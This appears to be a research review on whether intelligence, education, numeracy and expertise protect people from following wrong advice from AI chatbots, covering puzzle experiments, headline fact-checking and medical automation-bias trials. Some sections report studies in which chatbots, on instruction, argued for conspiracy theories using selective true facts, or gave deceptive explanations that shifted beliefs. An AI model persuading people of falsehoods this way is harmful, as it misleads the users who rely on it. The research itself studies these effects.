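People who avoided the assistant escaped its errors but also missed its right answers. In the second experiment, without a time limit, people who used the assistant once or never solved 51.5% of the puzzles. Those who used it more solved 80.0% when it was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, or about 50% on average. With the time limit, those who used it more did better, solving about 42% compared with 34%. People chose how much to use the assistant, so these results don't show how they would have done if they had chosen differently. But the results give no reason to think that avoiding the assistant was good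 judgement, even with one this unreliable.

Intelligence mattered more after people had consulted the assistant. In the first experiment, the odds ratio for following wrong advice was 0.23 per standard deviation of fluid intelligence, a very strong effect. The odds ratio for need for cognition was 0.74, with a margin of error from 0.36 to 1.51, so it could be anything from strongly protective to moderately harmful. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, with an odds ratio of 3.47.

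In the second experiment, trust again predicted how much participants followed the advice, but fluid intelligence and need for cognition did not. The result for intelligence differs from the earlier one, but the analysis seems to have combined right and wrong advice. People with good judgement follow more right advice and less wrong advice, and these effects could cancel out. The second experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether intelligence helps people reject wrong advice.

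The paper itself uses the third experiment as evidence on traits only in an analysis that pools all the data. This analysis measured the gap between people's odds of being right when the advice was right and when it was wrong. Each standard deviation of fluid intelligence multiplied that gap by 0.69, each of need for cognition by 0.83, and each of trust by 2.81. The accuracy of people with higher fluid intelligence or need for cognition thus depended less on the quality of the advice, though the effect for need for cognition was small and only just significant. The pooled data include the first experiment, where intelligence had strong effects, so they don't independently confirm those effects.

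In the first experiment, Shaw and Nave also tested need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty. People who scored high on it were more likely to adopt the assistant's answers, but their accuracy was not detectably different.

In the first experiment, fluid intelligence was a slightly stronger predictor than trust of whether people followed wrong advice. Trust was the strongest predictor in the second experiment and in the pooled analysis, but people rated their trust after the puzzles, so their ratings may partly reflect what happened during them. Low trust could have led people to notice errors, but noticing errors could also have lowered their trust. This is less of a problem for intelligence, which is unlikely to change after seven puzzles.

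### How large is the protection?

Shaw and Nave found that when people consulted the assistant and received a wrong answer, they adopted it in 73.2% of cases. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender", although some of these people would have given the tempting answer anyway. In 19.7% of cases the person overrode the assistant and gave the right answer, and in 7.1% they overrode it but were still wrong. The researchers' theory treats AI as a third system of thinking alongside intuition and deliberation. They classify the successful overrides as "cognitive offloading" because, in their view, these people kept reasoning while they used the assistant as a tool.

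Leaving aside the failed overrides, the odds of surrender were 73.2 to 19.7, or about 3.7 to 1, which means that people surrendered in 79% of the remaining cases. The odds ratio for fluid intelligence was 0.37 per standard deviation. For someone one standard deviation above the average, the odds fall to about 1.4 to 1, or 58%. The same calculation for all three traits gives:

| Trait | Odds ratio per standard deviation | Surrender at one standard deviation below average | Surrender at average | Surrender at one standard deviation above average |
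|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | 0.37 | 91% | 79% | 58% |
| Need for cognition | 0.46 | 89% | 79% | 63% |
| Trust in AI | 4.36 | 46% | 79% | 94% |

The percentages are approximate. The margin of error for the fluid intelligence odds ratio runs from 0.26 to 0.51, so the surrender rate in the more intelligent group could be between 49% and 65%. The true rate is probably higher than 58%, because the odds ratios come from a model that accounts for other differences between individuals, and such ratios usually correspond to smaller differences between whole groups.

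Even taken at face value, the protection is far from complete. A person who outscores 84% of others on the intelligence test still adopts the wrong answer more often than they correct it. Payment and feedback had an effect of about the same size, reducing adoption to 61% of the cases in which people either adopted or corrected the wrong answer. This is encouraging because incentives are much easier to change than intelligence.

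Need for cognition looks more protective here than in the first experiment, where it had no clear effect on following wrong advice. The two results are compatible, since 0.46 lies within the first experiment's wide margin of error. But the experiments measured different outcomes. A successful override requires finding the right answer as well as rejecting the wrong one, and people who enjoy puzzles may just be more willing to work them out.

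### Resisting the chatbot or solving the puzzle?

People who do well on intelligence tests also tend to do well on reflection puzzles. This alone could make them look resistant to wrong advice, even if they were as easily swayed as anyone else.

Suppose a strong reasoner solves 80% of the puzzles alone and a weak reasoner solves 20%, and that wrong advice makes each of them miss half of the puzzles they would have solved. The strong reasoner then gets 40% right, a loss of 40 points, and the weak one gets 10% right, a loss of 10 points. If all of their other answers match the assistant's, the strong reasoner follows 60% of the wrong advice and the weak one follows 90%. The odds ratio between them is 0.17, which makes strong reasoning look highly protective even though both lost the same share of their right answers.

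Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis compared right advice with wrong advice, but that comparison does not solve the problem. If right advice raises both people's accuracy to 95%, the strong reasoner's accuracy is 55 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, and the weak reasoner's is 85 points lower. The strong reasoner again appears to be less influenced, although we assumed that wrong advice was equally likely to make either of them abandon a right answer.

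Intelligence still helps with these puzzles. The strong reasoner in the example ends up with four times as many right answers because they can solve the puzzle themselves. There is no reason to expect the same benefit on questions that nobody can answer by reasoning, such as the side effects of a drug or the date of a treaty. A general habit of checking might protect intelligent people on such questions, but these experiments can't show whether they have one.

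Carelessness could also create a link between low intelligence scores and following wrong advice, because people who hurry through a study may copy the assistant's answers and then guess on the intelligence test. This is a bigger worry for the participants recruited online than for those in the first experiment, who sat in private cubicles in a laboratory. Carelessness alone is therefore unlikely to explain the strong result for intelligence in that experiment.

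A better test would record people's own answers first, then track who abandons the right ones. Jones and colleagues did this, although they did not measure intelligence. They found that people could tell good arguments from bad ones only if they had been confident in their original answer. When people were 50% confident, the language model talked them out of a right answer 82% of the time and a wrong one 83% of the time, according to the researchers' statistical model. When they were 90% confident, it succeeded 60% of the time against a right answer and 77% against a wrong one. Discernment, the gap between the two rates, rose from about one percentage point to 17.

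This fits the idea that knowing the answer protects people. But they also have to recognize when they know it, and participants were bad at this. About 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so keeping every answer they felt sure of would have preserved nearly as many errors as correct answers.

### Other kinds of questions

In their first three experiments, Jones and colleagues also measured need for cognition. People who scored one standard deviation higher were about four percentage points less likely to be persuaded. The researchers suggest that it takes effort to follow and answer a fluent argument full of information, and that people who dislike the effort may give in sooner.

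The effect is small compared with the advisor's overall persuasion rate, which was 84% in the final conversations of the first two experiments. It is also somewhat uncertain. Need for cognition was one of ten traits on the questionnaire, and after a correction for the number of tests, the effect on people's final choices just missed the usual threshold for significance, while the effect on their confidence remained significant. More importantly, the estimate combines right and wrong advice, so it shows that people who enjoy thinking are harder to persuade, but not that they are better at judging when to be persuaded.

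People's ratings of their own expertise in physics, logic and probability did not predict resistance to wrong answers, although those who claimed more expertise were slightly more accurate to begin with. However, only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so few participants were real experts.

Cognitive reflection is harder to study with Shaw and Nave's design, because the reflection puzzles were the task. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) used news headlines instead. The 589 participants rated how true each of 20 headlines seemed, from 1 to 5. An AI system then labelled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half of the labels were wrong. Half of the participants also saw a short explanation with each label, written by GPT-3, an older language model. At the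 end, everyone answered three reflection puzzles.

Wrong labels raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding explanations to the wrong labels increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. People who did well on the reflection puzzles were not detectably less affected, with or without an explanation. This is surprising because people who score high on such puzzles are usually better at telling true headlines from false ones. The researchers suggest that people may defer to a system that looks like a fact-checker instead of reflecting for themselves, or that reflective people may already have been judging headlines about as well as they could.

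A simpler explanation is that reflection doesn't help much without obvious clues that something is wrong. A reflective person may notice that a headline is implausible, but if an AI system supplies plausible details to support it, they can't tell whether those details are true just by thinking about them.

The study does not rule out a moderate benefit from reflection. It measured the trait with only three puzzles, and such a rough measure makes real effects harder to detect. The classic puzzles have also become too familiar, according to *The Behavioural Reflection Test*.

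According to the same 2026 paper, scores on these puzzles correlate with need for cognition, so even a clear result would not have shown which trait was responsible. Based on a back-calculation from the reported p-values, a reflection score one standard deviation higher could have reduced the effect of a wrong label by a quarter to a third, or not at all.

Trust mattered more, as it did in Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis. When there was no explanation, the effect of a wrong label was 0.38 points stronger on false headlines and 0.64 points stronger on true ones for each additional standard deviation of trust in the AI system. Here too, people rated their trust after the task, so it is again unclear which caused which.

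When the AI system explained why a false headline was supposedly true, people who said they knew more about the topic, if anything, believed the headline slightly more than other people did. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a reason, but people rated their knowledge after seeing the explanation, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel well informed.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the project, also covers 610 people who judged trivia statements. For trivia, wrong labels changed people's beliefs, but explanations had no detectable additional effect. These results need some caution because the paper's example of a trivia item has the answers reversed. It presents "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the statement that the box is bright orange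 as a deceptive explanation. Flight recorders are bright orange, so anyone who believed the "deceptive" explanation was right.

People believed false headlines about 0.35 points less when the explanation was logically invalid, meaning that it wouldn't prove the label correct even if it were true, than when it was valid. One invalid explanation supported a false headline about a Planned Parenthood event called "Abort-a-Palooza" by describing a bus tour with a different name. Validity had no detectable effect for true headlines or trivia. Good reasoners should be best at catching logical errors like this. But another explanation called a true headline about Joe Biden visiting American troops in Poland false, claiming that he had never visited troops there. That explanation is logically valid, so only someone who knew about the visit or looked it up could tell that it was wrong.

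## Do education and numeracy help, and what does research on false claims show?

People usually need to know something about a subject to reject a plausible false claim about it, and schools exist largely to teach that kind of knowledge. Well-educated people might therefore accept fewer wrong chatbot answers, but very few experiments have tested this.

### Schooling, numeracy and AI advice

Evidence is lacking partly because researchers often recruit students. Jones and colleagues recruited everyone in their first experiment from a university's pool of psychology undergraduates. Researchers can't use a group like that to test whether schooling matters, because its members have all had about the same amount.

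In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot. They randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the theory. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the first of the four studies, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it.

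The researchers then pooled the studies to find out whose beliefs were easiest to change. They measured the gap between the change in belief when the chatbot argued for a theory and the change when it argued against one. The gap was 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most persuadable quarter. More education was associated with a gap only 1.6 points smaller, while each additional standard deviation of trust in AI was associated with a gap 5.4 points larger.

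Even the small effect of education may be due to chance. Its p-value was 0.042, and it was one of about ten characteristics the researchers report. If none of the ten mattered, at least one p-value that low would appear about a third of the time. The measure also combines shifts toward and away from belief in a conspiracy theory, so educated people may have resisted good arguments against a theory as much as bad arguments for it. The result is therefore not evidence of better judgement.

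The evidence on numeracy is older and concerns a much simpler kind of advice. In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 people estimated the weight of a person in a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, and could revise their estimate. Some read that the figure came from an algorithm, and others read that it came from people in an earlier experiment. The average weight of advice was 0.45 in the first group and 0.30 in the second.

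More numerate participants relied more on the algorithm, with a correlation of 0.21. When the advice came from people, the correlation was −0.12, which could easily be chance. Both descriptions mentioned the estimates of earlier participants, so a better grasp of the value of averaging many guesses does not fully explain the difference. Numerate participants seem to have given the advice more weight because it came from an algorithm.

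The more numerate participants were right to rely on the algorithm in this case, since the person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds. If numerate people rely as much on a system that is wrong, numeracy could make overreliance worse, but Logg and colleagues did not test bad advice in this experiment. Numeracy also accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how much people relied on the algorithm. A better test of whether numeracy protects against overtrust would use a chatbot that sometimes misstates a percentage or a risk, since being good with numbers could help people notice the mistake.

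### Who can tell true headlines from false ones?

Psychologists know far more about who believes false news than about who overtrusts chatbots. In the usual experiment, people read a mix of true and false headlines and judge which are true.

*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) analysed raw data from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements about whether headlines were true or false. People were right 68% of the time, and about equally often for true and false headlines. The paper used signal detection theory to estimate how each characteristic was related to people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, and to their general tendency to answer "true" or "false".

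| Characteristic | Ability to tell true from false | General lean |
|---|---|---|
| More analytic thinking | Better (+0.66) | Towards "false" (−0.19) |
| Older | Better (+0.38) | Towards "false" (−0.19) |
| More education | No clear difference (+0.07) | Towards "true" (+0.10) |
| Republican rather than Democrat | Worse (−0.42) | Towards "true" (+0.12) |
| Headline suits the reader's party | No clear difference (+0.10) | Towards "true" (+0.29) |

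For comparison, average ability was 1.19. The size of each estimate depends on how the researchers scaled the characteristic, so the estimates' directions are more informative than their ranking.

In the experiments, people who did better on reflection puzzles, a measure of analytic thinking, showed better judgement and more doubt. Education's link with better judgement was close to zero, with a margin of error from 0.00 to 0.13, and educated people were slightly more inclined to believe whatever they read.

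Among people with the same score on the reflection puzzles, extra years of schooling seem to add little to the ability to judge headlines. Graduates as a group could still do better than this estimate implies, if universities attract analytic people or make students more analytic.

*Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world*, which covers 4,733 people in five countries, also reports little benefit from education. More educated people were, if anything, very slightly more likely to believe misinformation about the virus (by 0.04 standard deviations), while people with better numeracy were less likely to believe it. The outcome was belief in false statements, so more numerate people may have been better judges or may only have been more sceptical. Still, numeracy looks more promising than education here, unlike in the weight-guessing experiment, where better numeracy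 was associated with more reliance.

Older people were better than younger people at recognising false news, even though they are, on average, less familiar with digital technology and share more false news. Sultan and colleagues suggest that accumulated knowledge may be the reason, but they warn that older people who take part in online experiments may be unusually comfortable online. If the result holds more generally, familiarity with a technology does not make someone good at judging the information they find there.

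The difference between the parties is also hard to interpret, because false news in the United States tends to favour Republican positions and true news Democratic ones. A Republican who believes whatever suits their party will therefore make more mistakes than a Democrat who does the same. According to *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, Democrats judged news more accurately but were no better at knowing when their own judgements were correct. People need that ability to decide when to accept a chatbot's answer over their own.

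### Do able people reason towards what they already believe?

Psychologists disagree about why people believe false news. Some think people mostly go with their first impression and would usually do better if they stopped to think. Others think people use their reasoning to defend what they already believe. If so, the most able people may be the most biased, because they are best at finding arguments for their own side. Sultan and colleagues call this motivated reflection, and other researchers call it motivated numeracy when the ability is skill with numbers.

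The two accounts make different predictions about political headlines. If people mainly fail to reflect, analytic thinking should help whichever party a headline favours. If able people reason towards their own side, analytic thinkers should lean more strongly towards headlines that suit their party. The combined data partly support both accounts. Analytic thinkers were better at telling true headlines from false ones, and this advantage did not detectably depend on party. But their lean towards headlines that suited their party was also somewhat stronger than other people's, by 0.16.

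These estimates can be combined to measure a reader's tendency to accept a false headline, which is their general lean toward accepting headlines minus half of their ability to tell true ones from false ones. One step up in analytic thinking lowers this tendency by 0.52 (0.19 + 0.33), while one step up in political agreement raises it by only 0.14. Analytic readers should therefore be less likely than others to believe a false headline, even when it favors their party.

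For true headlines, one step up in analytic thinking raises acceptance by 0.33 − 0.19, or 0.14, but each step of political disagreement takes away 0.18. Analytic readers may therefore have little or no advantage when a true headline strongly contradicts their politics. On these estimates, analytic thinking helps people reject false headlines that suit their politics more than it helps them accept true ones that don't.

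However, the evidence for motivated reflection is fragile. Several studies with large, representative samples failed to find the effect. Sultan and colleagues note that small studies could miss it because it is small, but this can't explain why large ones missed it too. They advise caution about their own result and suspect that some of the disagreement arises because researchers apply the idea to different abilities, including numeracy, education and intelligence.

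People may also favour claims that suit their party for reasons that have little to do with defending it. They are more likely to have seen congenial news before, and familiar headlines are more believable whether or not they are true. They may also regard their own side's sources as more reliable, and someone who trusts an unreliable source can reason fairly from it and still end up with a false belief. APA's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* describes research in which differences in how credible people found a source helped to explain why conservatives and liberals believed misinformation from different sources.

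Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, analysed 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People's ability to tell true headlines from false ones did not detectably differ between headlines that suited their politics and headlines that did not. They doubted headlines that went against their politics much more, including true ones, but were not especially gullible about headlines that suited their politics. Overall, they made slightly larger errors by doubting true headlines than by believing false ones.

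### What media-literacy lessons do to belief in true headlines

If people already doubt too much true news, teaching them to be suspicious could do harm. Pfänder and Altay cite recent evidence that media-literacy tips, fact-checks and educational games may all reduce belief in true news as well as false. Sultan and colleagues describe a similar finding by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, who re-examined an apparent improvement in spotting misinformation. People had become more likely to call any headline false, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

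Other lessons do seem to improve judgement. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* reports tests of short videos about manipulation techniques such as emotional language and false dichotomies, which present two options as if there were no others. One test item was "People are either part of the solution or they are part of the problem." People who watched the videos got better at recognising the techniques and at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones. Unlike general advice to be careful, the videos gave them something specific to look for.

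A lesson can improve discernment and still leave people with less accurate beliefs. Suppose people accept 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, and a lesson lowers these figures to 67% and 30%. Their discernment, the gap between the two figures, rises from 30 to 37 percentage points. If half of 100 headlines are false, they avoid five false beliefs and lose 1.5 true ones. But if only five of the 100 are false, they avoid 0.5 false beliefs and lose nearly three true ones. Pfänder and Altay make the same point about real news, most of which is true. A lesson about chatbots has the same problem if the chatbot is usually right.

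### What happened when ChatGPT checked the headlines

Readers can also ask a chatbot whether a headline is true. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested this with 2,159 Americans and 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group saw only the headlines, a second also saw a ChatGPT 3.5 verdict for every headline, a third could click to see the verdict, and a fourth saw correct fact-checks written by people. Within each group, some participants said whether they believed the headlines and others said whether they would share them.

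ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and expressed uncertainty about the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, labeling only three as true and four as false, and expressing uncertainty about 13. The researchers think its training data may not have included some of the more recent stories.

Seeing the verdicts did not improve people's judgement. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who saw every verdict than among those who saw none, though this difference could be due to chance. Correct verdicts on false headlines did not detectably reduce belief in them, perhaps because many readers had already rejected those headlines. But belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT labelled false fell by about 13 points, and belief in the two false headlines it labelled uncertain rose by 9 points. These six headlines account for roughly 3.5 points of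 the 4.5-point difference in discernment.

The rise in belief when ChatGPT gave an uncertain answer is worrying because a chatbot should give such answers when it can't tell whether a claim is true. Readers may have taken "I don't know" to mean "possibly true". But this result comes from only two headlines, so it might not hold for others.

The human fact-checks increased discernment by 18 points, mainly by raising belief in true headlines. This doesn't show that people trust human fact-checkers more than AI, because the human checks were always right and included comments on the publisher's reputation, and nobody told readers that a person had written them. DeVerna and colleagues also collected this group's data about a year after the others.

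When participants could choose whether to see the verdicts, about half opened nearly all of them and the rest opened few. Participants were no more likely to open a verdict for a false headline than for a true one. Yazan and colleagues found the same all-or-nothing pattern when people could check a chatbot's answers on the web.

People who opened the verdicts were also more likely to believe the false headlines, even those that ChatGPT correctly called false. The difference was 29 points. Reading a correct verdict presumably did not cause this. People may have opened the verdicts to confirm headlines they already believed, and ignored the verdict when it disagreed.

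Today's chatbots can search the web and would probably be unsure about far fewer headlines. A more accurate chatbot would help people more if they followed its verdicts. But readers in the study followed some of the chatbot's mistakes and apparently gained nothing from its correct verdicts on false headlines, and greater accuracy would not remove that problem.

### Chatbots that argue for false claims

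Unlike a single verdict under a headline, a chatbot can answer objections and keep supplying evidence. In the conspiracy experiments, this made false claims about as persuasive as true ones. The standard version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for a conspiracy theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against one. People rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than those against them.

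People would need a lot of specific knowledge to resist such arguments. A typical conversation contained about a dozen concrete, checkable claims about the theory, and few people, however well educated, know enough about chemtrails or Area 51 to check them as they read. Even checking every claim might not be enough. In the quarter of conversations whose claims were most accurate, the chatbot still raised belief in the theory by about 11 points in each of the first two studies. It selected true facts that seemed to support the theory and left out the context.

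The same mechanism appears in political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27%, largely because the models used more information in their arguments. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate. Readers who take detail as a sign of reliability will therefore sometimes trust less accurate claims more.

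Differences between chatbots mattered far more than differences in education. In the last of the conspiracy studies, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points when told to argue for a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite the instruction, so belief fell by 14 points. In an earlier study, Costello and colleagues improved people's beliefs without requiring anything of them, by instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by almost two-thirds, while its ability to debunk them hardly changed.

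Political identity and age were not reliably associated with how much people changed their views. Trust in AI was, as in several of the experiments described earlier, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) cites two other studies in which people who distrusted AI were harder to persuade. But people who trusted AI were swayed more by true arguments as well as false ones, so distrust would have protected them from the false arguments but also kept them from being persuaded by the true ones.

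Knowing the answer seems to offer some protection, based on a quiz given to 1,242 people in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each. Most chatted with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, who tried to persuade them of the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for right answers and knew that their partner's input might not be helpful.

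People without a partner got 70% of the questions right. The figure rose to 82% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55% when it argued for the wrong one. Wrong arguments reduced the number of right answers by about a fifth. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, wrong advice reduced it by more than half among people who consulted the assistant. The quiz takers' payment and the warning about their partner may explain some of the difference. The quiz takers also knew more of the answers to begin with.

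Some quiz takers remained at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it. They went along with Claude 72.6% of the time before this and 60.5% afterwards. Recognising one error seems to have made them doubt its other arguments. Across the whole quiz, agreement with Claude's wrong arguments fell by 1.6 percentage points per question, but agreement with its right arguments did not detectably fall, so the growing doubt was at least partly specific to its wrong arguments. Knowledge of one subject may therefore help people judge a chatbot on others. This could be one way education helps, but Liu and colleagues leave the effects of education and digital literacy to future research.

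### From headlines to chatbot answers

The weak results for education probably apply to chatbots. Schooling made little difference to judgements of headlines, belief in COVID-19 misinformation or persuasion by a chatbot, and the small differences were not all in the same direction. General schooling is a poor substitute for knowing the subject of the question. The results don't rule out a benefit from relevant education, such as a nurse's training when the question is about a drug.

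The strong result for analytic thinking is harder to apply to chatbot answers. False headlines often contain absurd claims or overheated language, which people are more likely to notice if they stop to think. But Danry and colleagues detected no protection from reflection once an AI system had labelled the headlines. A chatbot's wrong answers also tend to have the same calm tone as its right ones, so they would rarely contain the warning signs that the inoculation videos teach.

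Headlines come from many publishers, some much more reliable than others. Sultan and colleagues found that people judged headlines better in experiments that displayed the source, although Pfänder and Altay found no clear benefit. A chatbot's name can't help people judge its answers, because the same name is attached to every answer, right or wrong. Links to outside sources might help, but only if people open them and can tell which ones to believe.

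People also usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know. They see headlines without looking for them, often about politicians or events they have already heard of, whereas someone who asks about an unfamiliar symptom has little to compare the answer with. A chatbot also tailors its answers to the user. If the user raises an objection, the chatbot responds to it, which may remove the doubt that would have led the user to check.

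The headlines in these experiments may also be too easy to judge. Most researchers take their false headlines from fact-checking websites, which tend to cover conspicuous falsehoods. Pfänder and Altay found three articles that used headlines collected directly from news outlets soon after publication. People in those studies were worse at telling true from false and tended to believe too much rather than too little. Fact-checkers haven't selected a chatbot's mistakes either, so these three articles may be the better guide to how people treat those mistakes.

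Nearly all of the news-headline experiments used equal numbers of true and false stories, so older and more analytic people lost little accuracy by tending to judge stories false. They would lose more if they were equally sceptical of a chatbot that is usually right.

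## Do professionals catch a chatbot's errors in their own field?

Doctors, lawyers and programmers often ask chatbots about subjects they know well. Experiments suggest that expertise helps people notice wrong answers, but experts still accept many of them, even after training in how chatbots fail. Most of the useful experiments have tested doctors.

### From autopilots to chatbots

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. It includes errors of commission, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false warning, and errors of omission, as when a pilot overlooks a fault because no warning appeared. A doctor can likewise adopt a chatbot's wrong diagnosis, or fail to think of a disease because the chatbot did not mention it.

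Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found automation bias in beginners and experts, and in individuals and teams, and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. They also found that experts can become complacent, meaning they stop monitoring an automated system closely enough, and that simple practice does not fix this. Complacency occurs when the automated task competes with other tasks for people's attention.

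This competition for time helps explain why people check less as a system becomes more reliable. If a chatbot makes a mistake in half of its summaries of patients' records, a doctor who checks them will often find one. If it makes a mistake in one summary in 200, the doctor can check for weeks without finding any, while patients wait. Checking less may be sensible if the time does more good elsewhere, but the doctor will then miss the rare mistake.

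An eye-tracking study of mammography, the X-ray screening test for breast cancer, supports the idea that radiologists' knowledge helps them only if they look closely enough to use it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the typical reader's detection rate for cancers fell from 71% to 39% when an AI system failed to flag them. The readers also spent less time looking at those cases.

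### Experienced radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. The 27 participants rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. With each image they saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

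The last column of this table combines the other two, given that 70% of those 40 suggestions were right:

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Rated correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

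Wrong AI suggestions did the least harm to the very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They agreed with right suggestions about as often as the beginners did, so their experience seems to have improved their judgement rather than simply making them more sceptical.

Even so, someone who copied every suggestion would have rated 70% of the 40 mammograms correctly. The inexperienced radiologists did worse because they rejected a fifth of the right suggestions and still misrated most of the images that came with wrong ones. The very experienced radiologists did about as well as someone who copied every suggestion, because they gained about as much by catching errors as they lost by rejecting right suggestions.

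The most experienced group had only five people, so its results are uncertain. Everyone saw a suggestion for every image, so the experiment can't show how many of the mistakes they would have made without one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the AI system was simulated, so the figures don't directly describe what happens in hospitals.

Other research suggests that experts reject too much good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* cites a study in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. It also cites Logg and colleagues, who found that professional forecasters relied less on an algorithm than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

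A more recent experiment gave junior and senior trainees the same wrong answers. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, asked 20 doctors training in radiology what they would do for 15 invented patients, such as order a biopsy or wait for the next annual screening. For each patient, the trainees read a description of the scan and an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, which was sound for some trainees and wrong for others.

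The ten junior trainees chose the right action 77.3% of the time when the estimate was sound and 45.3% when it was wrong. When the patient had cancer, their score fell from 92% to 48%. The ten senior trainees, who had all completed a placement in breast imaging, scored 90.7% with sound estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones.

The senior trainees resisted wrong advice far better than the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study, probably because the errors they saw were easier to spot. The wrong estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the sound ones, and anyone who understood the written descriptions of the scan results could see that the estimates did not fit. The radiologists had to interpret the images themselves.

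The trainees also had to rate their confidence in every estimate, which may have prompted them to question it. The senior trainees' median rating was 5 out of 5 for sound estimates and 1 for wrong ones. The junior trainees' ratings were 4 and 3, so they trusted the wrong estimates somewhat less but often still accepted them.

### Trained physicians with flawed advice from ChatGPT

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

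The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients described in writing. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as conventional medical resources. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for 22 physicians. For the other 22, they deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. About 70% of each group chose to use ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors.

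The scores measured reasoning as well as the final answer. According to the trial's registered plan, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for naming up to three plausible diagnoses, listing findings for and against each, choosing the best diagnosis and proposing sensible next steps. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with partly flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. For the single best diagnosis, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

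These averages include the three patients for whom both groups had unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those patients, the whole difference came from the other three, where flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points. If the 30% of physicians who did not consult ChatGPT lost nothing, the rest lost about 40 points on average.

Every physician in the trial had received the training, so the results show that trained experts remain vulnerable to flawed advice. The training may have helped, though, because untrained physicians might have done even worse. Finding out would require randomly assigning only some physicians to receive it.

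The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it is hard to say how much of the loss was overreliance. A physician who spotted and rejected a flawed recommendation still had to diagnose the patient unaided, and would probably score lower than a colleague who received good advice. Part of the difference between the groups therefore reflects how useful the unaltered advice was.

A related trial suggests that the advice was very useful. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on AI-trained physicians in Pakistan who were randomly assigned either conventional resources alone or a language model as well. Of the 58 who finished, those with the language model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. Physicians given partly flawed advice in the other trial scored 73.3%, well above 42.6%, but the two trials are not closely comparable.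 The groups with unaltered advice scored 84.9% in that trial and 71.4% in this one, so the patients, the physicians or the way they received the advice must have differed.

In the related trial, the language model working alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so the physicians must have rejected or overlooked some good advice. Even after training, physicians may have been prone to both following bad advice and ignoring good advice. A later trial of 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a prompt meant to help them decide how closely to check each piece of advice.

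### Doctors and chatbots make some of the same mistakes

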